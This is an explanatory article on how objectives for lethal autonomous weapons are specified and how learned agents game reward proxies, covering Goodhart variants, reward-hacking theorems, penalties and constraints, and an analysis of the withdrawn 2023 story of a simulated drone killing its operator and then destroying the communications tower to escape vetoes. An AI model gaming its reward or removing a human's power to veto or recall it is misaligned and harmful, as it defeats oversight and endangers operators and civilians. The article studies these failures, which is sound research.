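# Specifying objectives for lethal autonomous weapons, and the risk that they game the measure

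## Objectives, stand-in measures and autonomous weapons

An *autonomous weapon* is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Official definitions differ slightly, as Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) shows. The US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) refer to weapons that "select and engage" targets without human intervention, and a group of government experts that meets under a UN weapons convention adds that the weapon must "identify" them. Some old weapons fit the definition, such as the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered US Navy service in 1980 to shoot down missiles and aircraft. It searches, tracks and fires with no operator input during the engagement, though the United Kingdom argued in 2018 that a gun working to its controller's parameters detects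 targets but does not really select them. An autonomous weapon need not use artificial intelligence, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out. A drone is not an autonomous weapon if a remote pilot decides when it fires.

The operator of an autonomous weapon typically chooses a kind of target and an area, and the weapon finds the specific objects to attack. According to an explanation in a UN transcript of the expert group's September 2026 session, a system still counts as autonomous when people choose only the class of targets and the system chooses which objects in that class to engage. The operator may therefore not know which object the weapon will hit, when, or where, so the instructions have to specify in advance everything the operator cares about.

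A system's *objective* is what its makers built or trained it to bring about, written in a form the system can act on. "Neutralize threats" is not yet an objective in this sense, because no sensor can detect a threat directly. Someone has to turn the phrase into quantities a machine can measure, and the result may differ from what the commander wanted in ways nobody noticed at the time.

### Proxies, and what optimization does to them

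A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for something that matters but that nobody can measure directly. For example, exam marks are a proxy for learning, and a radar's signal is a proxy for the presence of an air-defence battery. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) distinguishes between what a designer wants, what the designer writes into the system, and what the system then does. *Misspecification* is a gap between the first two, whether or not anything exploits it.

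Machine learning can exploit the gap between an objective and its stand-in measure, and *reinforcement learning* is especially prone to this. In reinforcement learning a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, usually a simulated one, and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. Its early actions are close to random. Over very many attempts, training makes the actions that led to higher total reward more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug nearer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. Nobody tells the robot how to carry a mug. Training strengthens any behaviour that raises the reward, including behaviour the designer would have forbidden if anyone had thought of it. A program that learned to choose its actions through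 such training is a *learned agent*. A *rule-based weapon*, by contrast, fires when its sensor readings meet conditions that a person wrote by hand.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the standard example of a system gaming its measure, an agent trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Human players take the goal to be finishing quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race, and used it as the reward. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

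The learning algorithm had worked correctly. Specification gaming, also known as reward hacking or proxy gaming, means scoring well on the written objective in a way that defeats its purpose. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) attribute such behaviour to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the algorithm. They add that a strong algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weak one would miss, so an error in the specification can matter more as the learning improves. Dharna and colleagues point out that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been elsewhere or the course had had no lagoon. Nobody can tell whether a reward is safe by reading the reward alone. This is a difficulty for weapons, because an enemy deliberately changes the environment they operate in.

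*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure stops tracking its goal once people or machines are under pressure to raise it. Rudner and Toner mention the compulsory staff course, where managers want employees to understand the material but require attendance, so employees sit through a session they mostly ignore. The best-known military case is the American body count in Vietnam.

### Four levels of objective in one mission

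In war, people set objectives at four levels: the campaign's measure of success, the mission order, the weapon's target profile and, if the weapon contains a learned agent, the reward used in training. Different people usually write them. An attack on enemy air defences can involve all four, and part of the objective is lost each time it is translated from one level to the next. Suppose a commander cannot send aircraft over a region because radar-guided missiles cover it.

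The commander wants freedom to fly. Staff officers cannot measure that directly, so they track indicators, perhaps the number of enemy radars destroyed. Measuring progress in a war by indicators such as attacks, territory held or enemies killed is called *campaign assessment*. The radar count is already an imperfect measure of freedom to fly. If a radar crew switches off its set for fear of attack, aircraft can fly freely, at least for the moment, but the count does not rise. It does rise when staff mistake a destroyed decoy for a radar.

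The mission order comes next. Sari describes how NATO doctrine narrows a commander's guidance to a single strike. Staff search for candidate targets and build a file on each, others check the intelligence, a review decides whether the target is lawful, and the joint force commander approves a prioritized list. Before firing, the attacking unit must still confirm that it has found the listed target. Mobile radars move too often for this process, so in our example the order names an area and a period: suppress the air defences in this sector between two and four in the morning. The order omits the reason for those hours, which is that strike aircraft will be passing. If headquarters cancels the strike, a pilot who knows the reason will ask whether to carry on, but a weapon that holds only coordinates and times cannot.

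In the weapon, the order becomes a *target profile*, the set of sensor readings that the weapon treats as a target. The profile of the Harpy, an Israeli munition for attacking air defences, is a library of radar signatures. The Harpy flies to a defined area, circles, compares any emission it detects with the library and dives on a match without human approval. Beforehand, people choose the category of target, assemble the library and set how certain a match must be. Sari treats this design as conservative because the hostile emission is what defines the category. He contrasts it with a configuration modelled on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb that matches camera images against learned features. In that configuration, much depends on how well the learned features correspond to the legally relevant ones.

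Even the Harpy's profile omits whatever the signal does not carry, such as who is standing near the antenna. The profile also fits one of the two levels above it, the mission order, better than the other, the campaign's count of destroyed radars. If the radar stops emitting before impact, the Harpy aborts its attack. That fulfills the mission order for as long as the radar stays off, but it adds nothing to the campaign's count.

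The Harpy matches signals against a stored library, so it has no training reward, but a learned agent built for the same job would need one. The natural reward would be 1 if the aircraft get through and 0 if they do not. Engineers seldom use such a reward alone because, as Booth, Knox and colleagues explain, rewards that match the true measure of success are often too sparse to learn from. Experts therefore replace them with denser ones found by ad hoc trial and error. Adding intermediate rewards to guide learning toward a distant goal is called *reward shaping*. Here the engineers might reward the agent for detecting a radar, closing in on it and destroying it.

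Shaping can change which behaviour is best. Krakovna and colleagues note that it may do so unless the shaping reward is "potential-based". Leaving aside the discount that most algorithms apply to later rewards, this means that the extra reward for moving from situation *s* to situation *s′* has the form

F(s, s′) = Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ is some score for how promising a situation is. The agent gains by making progress and pays the same amount back when it retreats, so a round trip earns nothing. The CoastRunners targets lacked this property, since they paid out afresh on every lap. (Krakovna and colleagues call those points a shaping reward, although they were the game's own score and not an addition by the researchers.) An air-defence agent with a fixed bonus for each radar lock would have the same fault, and might learn to lock on, break off and lock on again.

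An engineer would probably catch that fault quickly, but a subtler one is easier to miss. If the reward gives credit only for radars destroyed, not for radars that fall silent, training favours tactics that tempt crews to keep transmitting until the weapon arrives. The agent would score well even though the radars stayed on during the hours when the mission needed them off. This example is hypothetical, and no public record shows a weapon that behaves this way.

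### The law that a target profile stands in for

The law of war uses the word "objective" in a different sense. A *military objective* is an object that an attacker may lawfully strike, and Article 52(2) of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets two conditions for it. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralization must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The principle of *distinction* requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at military objectives and combatants. A target profile is a proxy for these tests, and it is a better proxy for some objects than for others. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) separates things that are military by nature, such as tanks,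 warships and military radars, from things that become military objectives only through use, purpose or location, such as a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. A weapon with a profile of that bus would still match it after it returned to civilian use, and would strike a civilian object. The misspecified profile would cause this harm without any gaming of the measure.

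Attackers have further duties, which a signature captures even less well. They must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and *proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Sari argues that nobody can make this comparison before knowing which object is the target and what surrounds it. If the weapon picks the object after launch, the operator cannot have finished the assessment at launch. On his reading, the ICRC by contrast expects operators to complete verification in advance, so lawyers disagree about when the duty must be met and, to some extent, about who or what performs it. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) focuses on commanders, arguing that distinction limits how, when and where they may deploy autonomous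 weapons but cannot support a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Whether weapons game their objectives is partly an empirical question, and the evidence varies widely in kind. Theory can show that a given objective favours a given behaviour under stated assumptions, such as when a mission reward gives a system reason to work around *veto and recall*, a human's power to forbid a proposed strike or to call the weapon off after launch. But theory can't establish that any existing weapon meets those assumptions. The 2023 story of a drone that killed its operator also counts only as theory, as a thought experiment, because although it spread as the report of a test, the officer who told it withdrew it.

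Armies that counted bodies, or that now award points for kills, provide evidence from real wars of people gaming a measure. Those people understood the purpose of their orders and stood to gain supplies or advance their careers. It is debatable how far the lesson applies to a program that has neither that understanding nor those incentives. Fielded weapons that fire on a sensor reading are a closer comparison, and they show the effects of a poor target profile outside the laboratory. But these weapons follow fixed rules and do not search for loopholes.

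Learned agents do search for ways to game their measures, and researchers have observed this in simulated combat. But a simulator has bugs that the physical world lacks, a failed attempt in it has almost no consequences, and researchers are more likely to write up a bizarre exploit than a dull success, so the published cases are weak evidence of how often gaming occurs. Flight tests don't depend on a simulator, but they are few, and engineers surround the agent with protections such as *run-time assurance*, a separate, simpler program that overrides an autonomous pilot when it is about to break a safety limit. Accident investigators can often establish in detail what a weapon did and why, which no other kind of evidence offers, but they have had only a handful of cases, nearly all with rule-based weapons. A hundred exploits in simulators and one friendly aircraft shot down therefore can't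 be compared by number, because the exploits are evidence about what learned agents tend to do under pressure to score, while the shoot-down is evidence about what follows when a target profile is wrong and nobody intervenes in time.

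## Theory: why "neutralize threats" and "strike the most targets" are hard to specify

Theory can show which written objectives go wrong and what someone would need to know to fix them. A small example with invented numbers illustrates most of the formal results.

### Six munitions

Suppose an agent controls six munitions, fires each at one target and earns a point for every vehicle it hits. It hits a supply truck with probability 0.9 and a missile launcher, which moves more often, with probability 0.3. The commander values a destroyed truck at 0.1 and a destroyed launcher at 5. Firing all six at trucks earns 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 points on average, for a military value of 0.54. Firing all six at launchers earns only 1.8 points on average, for a military value of 9. An agent trained to strike as many targets as possible will therefore choose the trucks and achieve about a seventeenth of the military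 value it could have.

The obvious repair is to weight the targets, as Ukraine does in its points scheme for kills. If a launcher hit earns 5 points and a truck hit still earns 1, six shots at launchers earn 9 points on average, against 5.4 for trucks, so the agent chooses the launchers. It would do so at any launcher weight above 3. But suppose the enemy then puts out decoys that look like launchers to the weapon's sensors. A decoy stands still, so the agent hits it with probability 0.9, and six shots earn 27 points on average for no military value.

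| Six shots at | Chance of a hit | Points, 1 per hit | Points, launchers weighted at 5 | Military value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks | 0.9 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0.54 |
| Launchers | 0.3 | 1.8 | 9 | 9 |
| Decoys | 0.9 | 5.4 | 27 | 0 |

The agent doesn't need a concept of a decoy for this to happen. It only has to learn that stationary objects that look like launchers are easy to hit. More accurate weights make the problem worse. A launcher is worth fifty trucks here, so the exact weight is 50, and at that weight the decoys yield 270 points. The weights correct the relative importance of trucks and launchers, but the decoys score points because they look like launchers without being launchers.

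### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of this kind of failure. A *policy* is a complete rule for how an agent acts in each situation, and J(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average. Write J₁ for the true reward and J₂ for the proxy. The two rewards are *hackable*, relative to a set of available policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

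J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, switching from π′ to π raises the proxy score but achieves less of what the designer wanted. Under the original scoring, switching from "all launchers" to "all trucks" raises the proxy score from 1.8 to 5.4 and lowers the value to the designer from 9 to 0.54.

A reward can leave things out and still be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms that matter equally. A reward for cleaning two of the rooms is unhackable, but a reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable because a clean attic scores higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Roughly, omissions are harmless if everything omitted matters no more in total than any single thing included. A reward for vehicles struck omits civilians, friendly troops and the munitions needed tomorrow, which together matter far more than a single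 vehicle.

Their main theorem concerns the set of all stochastic policies, meaning policies that may choose among actions at random with any probabilities. On this set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them is constant and so ranks nothing. The theorem holds in any environment with finitely many situations and actions. The reason is geometric. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum,

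J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a),

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s, and F(s, a) measures how often the policy does so, with later occasions counting for less. Each reward is therefore like a flat slope over the space of these frequencies. If two slopes tilt in different directions, some step leads up one and down the other, and the policies at either end of that step are a hackable pair. Considering only policies that score nearly the maximum, or only those that are nearly deterministic, does not help, since both sets still leave room for a small step in every direction.

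In the munitions example, a launcher weight of 5 ranks every possible split correctly as long as the agent must fire all six munitions at trucks or launchers and there are no decoys. Allowing the agent to hold fire is enough to make that ranking fail. Six shots at trucks earn 5.4 points and have a value of 0.54, while two shots at launchers, with four munitions saved, earn 3 points and have a value of 3, so the plan with more points is the worse one. If the agent may also randomize, only a weight of exactly 50 removes every such reversal.

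But an agent that maximizes its points would choose neither plan. It would correctly fire all six at launchers. The definition counts a reversal between any two plans in the set, including plans that training would never settle on. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is "arguably too strict" and that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. Still, the theorem means that nobody can declare a simplified combat reward safe for every policy from its formula alone.

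A perfect reward would not remove the problem if the agent trains in a simulator. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a parallel theorem in which the reward is correct but the simulator is slightly wrong about what follows from each action. Unless the simulator and reality rank all policies identically, or one of them rates all policies equally, some policy does better than another in the simulator and worse in reality. How much worse it can be depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose the reward for each step lies between 0 and 1 and the simulator's probability for any next event is off by at most one percentage point. For an agent with an effective planning horizon of 10 steps, the paper's formula limits the shortfall in reality to about 0.8 out of a possible total of 10. At 100 steps the limit rises to about 50 out of 100, which is very little protection for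 a long mission.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

The theorem doesn't specify how a proxy diverges from a goal. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, and all four can affect a target score at once.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the mildest variant. The measure equals the goal plus random error, M = G + error, so selecting the highest scores also selects for errors that inflate the score. If goal and error are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread, a contact that scores 10 above average is on average worth only 5 above average. Every inexact measure has this problem, but the expected loss can be calculated, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest variant to overcome, by ordinary Bayesian correction. This assumes that very large errors are rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value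 alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how often they occur. It separates a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Long-tailed errors favour Goodhart's law, and decoys are one way to create very large errors.

In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes the system into conditions where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the gauge's design limits. An image classifier may recognize launchers reliably from the angles in its training data, but an agent that manoeuvres for the highest classifier score ends up at angles nobody tested.

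*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone acts on the measure, or on something connected to it, and breaks its link to the goal. Wind speed data may show where to build windmills, but building enough of them changes the wind. Planners might notice that aircraft get through safely where few radars are transmitting, and order attacks that reduce transmissions. If the missile crews respond by relying on lookouts or a distant radar, transmissions fall but the aircraft are in as much danger as before.

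The fourth variant, *adversarial* Goodhart, requires a second party with its own goals. The decoys are an example, because the enemy works out what the weapon looks for and supplies cheap imitations. Manheim and Garrabrant also include the "cobra effect", named after a supposed episode in colonial India in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them, so that the incentive itself created the adversary. Similarly, an agent that earns a point for each threat it neutralizes benefits when there are more threats.

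An engineer can estimate random error from test data, but can learn much less from tests about how an enemy will respond, since the enemy can wait to see the weapon in use.

### Effort moves to what the score counts

Economists have studied a similar problem in how employers pay workers. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer who wants several things from a worker and can measure some of them better than others. The worker divides effort among the tasks, t = (t₁, …, tₙ), at a personal cost C(t), and produces a benefit B(t) for the employer. The employer sees only signals that reflect these efforts with random error, and pays a wage that rises with the signals. In the version the paper mainly analyses, the cost depends only on total effort, so higher pay for one task draws effort away from the rest. Its running example is a proposal to pay teachers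 by their pupils' test scores, which critics expected would make teachers neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

They conclude that an incentive for any one task becomes less desirable as the tasks that compete with it get harder to measure. A fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer has good objective measures of some of the output.

A weapon allocates munitions, fuel and time over the target, much as a worker allocates effort. Awarding points for vehicles struck shifts all three toward striking and away from anything that earns no points, such as a second pass to check a doubtful target. The fixed wage has no useful counterpart for a weapon. People on a fixed wage usually do some of the work anyway, but a learning algorithm given a constant reward has no basis for learning to favour one behaviour over another. For the same reason, the constant reward in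 Skalse and colleagues' theorem cannot be hacked.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's second remedy applies better to weapons. They find that an employer should group the easily measured tasks into one job and the remaining tasks into another. The weapon would then fly to an area and match a signal, while a person would judge whether the attack is worth making. This division fails when that judgement depends on an object the weapon picks after launch, which is the situation Sari worries about.

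Steven Kerr, a management scholar, used war to make a related point in 1975. In the summary by Stollak (2012), in *Politics and Work*, soldiers in the Second World War did not go home until their side had won, while soldiers in Vietnam went home when their tour of duty ended. Wanting to get home therefore gave the first group a reason to win that it did not give the second. The example illustrates an incentive and does not measure how differently the two groups fought. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an updated version of the article, argues that most organisms find out which activities are rewarded and then do them, or pretend to, "often to the virtual exclusion of activities not rewarded". The Cove, an Australian Army site, offers the article as a professional education exercise.

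In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, Boettger and Greer (1994) replied to Kerr that organizations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, so an apparently inconsistent reward system may be wise. This is plausible for a police department or an army, where people know about the unrewarded goal and may care about it. The argument does not apply to a reward function, because an agent trained only on A has no source from which to learn B.

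### What "neutralize" leaves open

"Strike the most targets" is at least easy to measure. "Neutralize threats" is closer to what a commander wants, but the engineer has to define more of it. The law lists neutralization separately from destruction and capture, so a target can be neutralized without being destroyed or captured. A radar whose crew has switched it off might count as neutralized, and so might a launcher that has run out of missiles. A commander can leave such cases to the judgment of the person carrying out the order, but a reward function has to assign each one a number.

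Surrender is especially important to specify because the law of war forbids attacking people who have clearly surrendered. If a launcher's crew climbs out with raised hands, the threat is over, but the launcher still matches the target profile, and a weapon rewarded for hits would still be rewarded for hitting it. To credit the weapon for the surrender instead, designers would have to define surrender in terms the sensors can detect. An enemy who learned the definition could then fake a surrender to protect a working launcher.

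Retreating soldiers generally remain lawful targets, and whether their retreat counts as success depends on the purpose of the order. It completes the mission if the aim was to clear a valley for a convoy, but the mission has failed if the aim was to keep that unit out of next week's battle. Both aims fit the words "neutralize the threat", but the first requires the weapon to let the soldiers go and the second requires it to stop them.

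Some threats also return, such as a radar that goes silent for an hour and then resumes. If the agent earns a point each time a radar falls silent, it can earn a second point from the same radar, much like hitting the reappearing targets in CoastRunners. Rewarding the agent for every minute without a detected threat avoids this problem, but the agent could then earn the reward by pointing its sensor at an empty field.

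Military advantage is hard to score for a different reason, which is that the value of destroying a target depends on a combination of circumstances. In the worked example, a launcher is worth 5 whatever else has happened. In a real operation, destroying the first launcher might open a route for aircraft while destroying the sixth adds nothing, and all six matter much less if headquarters cancels the flight. A reward can depend on combinations of circumstances, but someone has to supply the values. Thirty targets, each either destroyed or intact, have over a billion combinations, before counting the weather, the enemy's plans or the time of day.

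Proportionality adds civilian harm to the objective, and harm has no common unit with military advantage. The law prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm would be "excessive" relative to the advantage, and leaves that to judgement in each case. The simplest formula, a × (military advantage) − b × (civilian harm), resembles this test because the agent gains from an attack only when the weighted advantage exceeds the weighted harm, but it needs an exchange rate between a and b that the law does not provide. Reinforcement learning also maximizes reward over the whole mission. If a and b are both 1, an attack with an advantage of 1 and a harm of 5 loses 4 points by itself, but the agent would still favor it if it made possible later attacks worth 10 more points. The legal comparison includes only the concrete and direct advantage anticipated from the attack, so a remote or speculative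 gain of this kind could not justify it.

### Penalties and hard constraints

Engineers can deal with harm in two ways. They can subtract a penalty from the reward, so that the agent maximizes

J_R(π) − λ J_C(π),

where J_R is the expected reward, J_C the expected cost (for example civilian deaths) and λ the price per unit of cost. Or they can use a *constrained decision process*, in which the agent maximizes J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d, for some fixed limit d. The constraint takes harm out of the score and makes it a condition.

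A large enough reward will outweigh a penalty. Suppose an agent earns 5 points for hitting a launcher and loses 2 for each civilian death. An attack that destroys a launcher and kills two civilians still earns 1 point. If engineers later raise the launcher weight to 50 to correct its value relative to trucks, the agent gains from an attack that kills 24 civilians, even though the penalty is unchanged. A penalty for ignoring a recall order has the same weakness. Penalties work best when the designers really would accept the trade at the stated rate, as with fuel.

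A constraint keeps its meaning when someone adjusts the weights, but it has other problems. The standard version limits an average, so a limit of 0.1 deaths per mission allows one mission in a hundred to kill ten people if the rest kill no one. Below the limit, harm carries no penalty, so the agent has no incentive to reduce it. Sometimes no available action satisfies the constraint, so the engineers must decide beforehand which requirement to relax. A fixed limit also can't express proportionality, because the harm that proportionality permits varies with the military advantage. Finally, both the penalty and the constraint use detected harm as a proxy for actual harm, so they leave out anyone inside a building whom the sensors miss.

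*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) gives a small demonstration of how much depends on measuring the penalized behavior correctly. A simulated robot in a five-by-five grid could carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug, and its sensor reported a clean cell either way. Trained on the sensor alone, the robot hid dirt and delivered none. Osei then added a penalty for each act of hiding and for any dirt the robot was still carrying at the end. The retrained robot hid nothing and delivered two of the four units, but it was still carrying a third unit when it finished. It had also trained for longer and learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the penalty alone.

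In this grid the sensor's gain always equals the dirt delivered plus the cost. It follows that a hard cap of K on the cost would guarantee, in every single run and not just on average,

true result ≥ proxy score − K.

Osei derived this guarantee but did not train a robot under the cap. The equation holds because Osei built the grid and made the cost cover every way of raising the sensor score without delivering dirt. A weapon's designers can write costs only for the exploits they know about, so a new kind of decoy would break the equation and the guarantee would no longer hold.

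Constraints are most useful when they rely on something the weapon measures well. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that employers use constraints as substitutes for incentives where performance is hard to assess. The same reasoning favours limits on a weapon's area and operating time, which require only a position and a clock. These limit how many bad choices the weapon can make, though they don't improve how it chooses targets.

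### Whether a hackable proxy can be good enough

Almost any combat reward is hackable in the strict sense, so the practical question is how much that matters. One reply is that the damage comes from strong optimization, which designers can limit. *Embedded Agency* argues that a proxy tends to work for typical behaviour, and that optimizing too hard pushes behaviour outside the typical range. The worked example supports this. If the agent divides its six munitions evenly among trucks, launchers and decoys, it scores 13.8 points instead of 27, but the value it achieves is 3.18 instead of 0. However, restraint reduces the value achieved when the score is sound. With no decoys present, an even split between trucks and launchers achieves only 4.77 of the 9 available.

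Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimizing a proxy eventually lowers the true reward, and how much reward is lost by stopping early to prevent this. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, blended each pair into proxies at varying distances from the true reward, and optimized the proxies increasingly hard in small artificial environments. In 19.3 percent of the experiments the true reward first rose and then fell. They also devised a rule that stops training once the proxy improves too little relative to how much behaviour is changing. It prevented the fall in every experiment, but lost on average between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. The 19.3 percent does not transfer to carefully designed combat rewards, because it comes from random rewards in simple environments. The stopping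 rule's requirement does still apply to them. The rule needs an upper bound on how far the proxy differs from the true reward, and if the bound is wrong, the result may be as bad as with no rule. When the proxy is a target score, an enemy can increase that difference after training has ended.

The other reply is to give the agent few choices. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite list of policies, there is a useful proxy that is unhackable without exactly copying the true ranking. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a technical condition that their proof needed.) The theorem does not show whether a given score is such a proxy. Guarantees for a particular reward can be very narrow. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its corrected reward is unhackable relative to just two policies, the best one under that reward and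 a reference policy. This guarantee is still useful if the reference is a tactic people already trust.

Limiting an agent to a few actions rules out exploits like circling a lagoon, which depend on a long sequence of moves that nobody foresaw, but it gives much less protection against an enemy. The agent in the example could only choose which object to fire at, and it still fired all six munitions at decoys.

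## Thought experiment: the 2023 story of the drone that killed its operator

The best-known story about a weapon gaming its objective involves a drone that could fire on the person supervising it. Col. Tucker "Cinco" Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told the story in London in May 2023 as something that had happened in a simulator. About a day after the story spread, he withdrew that claim but still called the outcome plausible.

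### What Hamilton said

Hamilton was speaking at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit on combat air and space power, held at the society's headquarters on 23 and 24 May. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023), a long roundup by two of the society's editors, summarized his talk in a few paragraphs under a heading that alluded to Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Hamilton had helped develop a system that takes control of an F-16 to prevent a crash, and he was flight-testing F-16s that could dogfight by themselves. He warned that AI is easy to deceive and finds highly unexpected ways to reach its goals.

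In Hamilton's example, the Air Force was training a drone in simulation to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites. The drone earned points for destroying a site, but a human operator made the final decision on each strike. Sometimes the drone identified a site correctly and the operator told it not to attack, so it missed the points. The drone then killed the operator, Hamilton said, "because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective". After the trainers deducted points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to send the refusals.

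As with Osei's cleaning robot, the penalty covered only the exploit the trainers already knew about, so the drone could still silence the operator another way without being penalized.

### The denial and the correction

The story spread on Thursday 1 June. The programmer Willison (2023) posted the passage on his blog that day, and The Guardian ran a report that opened by describing the test as fact. Further down, the report quoted Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, who had told the news site Insider that the Air Force had "not conducted any such AI-drone simulations". She said Hamilton's comments had apparently been taken out of context and "were meant to be anecdotal".

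*US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI in conflict* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2023) excerpts the newspaper's follow-up of 3 June, which dates the denial to the evening of Thursday, 1 June. At 12:55 a.m. on 2 June, Vice (2023), which had also run the story, changed its headline and text because of the denial. Air Force Times (2023) dates Stefanek's statement to 2 June, perhaps because she repeated it to several outlets.

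The society corrected its report on 2 June after Hamilton contacted it, and The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A "Thought Experiment"* reproduces the new wording. Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and said the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had not tested any weaponized AI in this way, "real or simulated". He therefore withdrew every event in the story, including the penalty and the attack on the tower. But he maintained that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment "to realize that this is a plausible outcome", and that the example illustrated real challenges.

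The two explanations don't quite agree. "Taken out of context" implies the fault lay with the people who reported the talk, while "mis-spoke" implies it lay with Hamilton. His quoted words, "We were training it in simulation", are hard to read as hypothetical in any context. The War Zone also pointed out that press officers at headquarters might not know about an obscure virtual test at Eglin, the Florida air base where Hamilton commanded a test group. That was a reasonable ground for doubting Stefanek's denial, but Hamilton was in a much better position to know, and he too said the test never took place. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators in a simulation* found no evidence that the incident occurred as described. Neither Hamilton nor the society named the outsider who devised the thought experiment. When DefenseScoop asked to interview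 Hamilton for *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled drone* (2023), the Air Force replied only with a short statement.

The story therefore shows only that Hamilton, an experienced test pilot, considered the outcome plausible. It is not evidence of anything a machine has done. Even as first told, it lacked a date, a description of the simulator and a number of trials, which a reader would need to judge a test result. Hamilton was partly right that nobody needs an experiment to see that the outcome is plausible. Reasoning alone can show that some scoring rules would reward a drone for removing its operator, but whether training would produce that behaviour depends on how the engineers build the simulator and the agent.

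### What a real test would have needed

The simulator would have had to include the operator and the tower as objects that a missile could destroy. A simulator for practising attacks on missile sites needs neither, because the operator's decision could reach the drone as a yes or a no from outside the simulated world, where the drone cannot shoot. The drone would also have had to be able to target things other than missile sites. The agent with six munitions could target only trucks, launchers or decoys, so it could not have fired at its operator, however much reward that would have earned.

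The drone would also have had to keep earning points after the operator's death. It could do so only if the trial continued and the drone was allowed to fire when it received no order, instead of needing approval before each launch.

The operator's refusal would also have had to block the launch or cancel the points. If the drone could disregard a "no", it could strike the site anyway and leave the operator alone. The approval rule would have had to cover only missile sites, since the drone evidently needed no permission to fire at its operator. The War Zone asked whether the drone had been able to rewrite its own parameters, given that it was supposed to need human approval for a strike. With such a rule, it would not have needed to. That is a strange way to design a safeguard, but an engineer could do it by accidentally attaching the check to the list of targets instead of the weapon.

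Finally, training would have needed enough trials for the drone to find the strategy. Hamilton said that the system "started realising" that the operator was keeping it from earning points, but ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't require that. The drone would only have to hit the operator by chance in a few early trials and score higher than usual. Suppose that hitting the operator takes five particular choices in a row, and that an untrained drone makes each of them one time in ten. The accident would then happen about once in 100,000 trials, which would require a fast simulator rather than flight tests. The operator would also have to refuse strikes often, because otherwise killing the operator would barely raise the score. An agent that plans ahead with a model of its surroundings might need fewer accidents, but the model would have to include what happens when the operator dies.

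The second half of the story could only have happened if the penalty covered the operator but not the tower, and if the drone treated a lost radio link as permission to fire. The War Zone asked why the designers would deduct points for an attack on friendly forces when they could have ruled it out entirely, for instance with a *geofence*, a software boundary inside which the drone may not fire. A geofence around the operator and the tower would have prevented both attacks if the drone knew its position and could not override the fence.

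All of this is possible, and a programmer could build a small version fairly easily. But if someone builds a simulator in which the drone can kill its operator and score higher by doing so, and a learning algorithm finds that strategy, the result mostly confirms that the algorithm works. The behaviour would be more informative if it appeared in a simulator whose designers had included the operator for some other reason and had not expected an attack.

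### Sceptics and defenders

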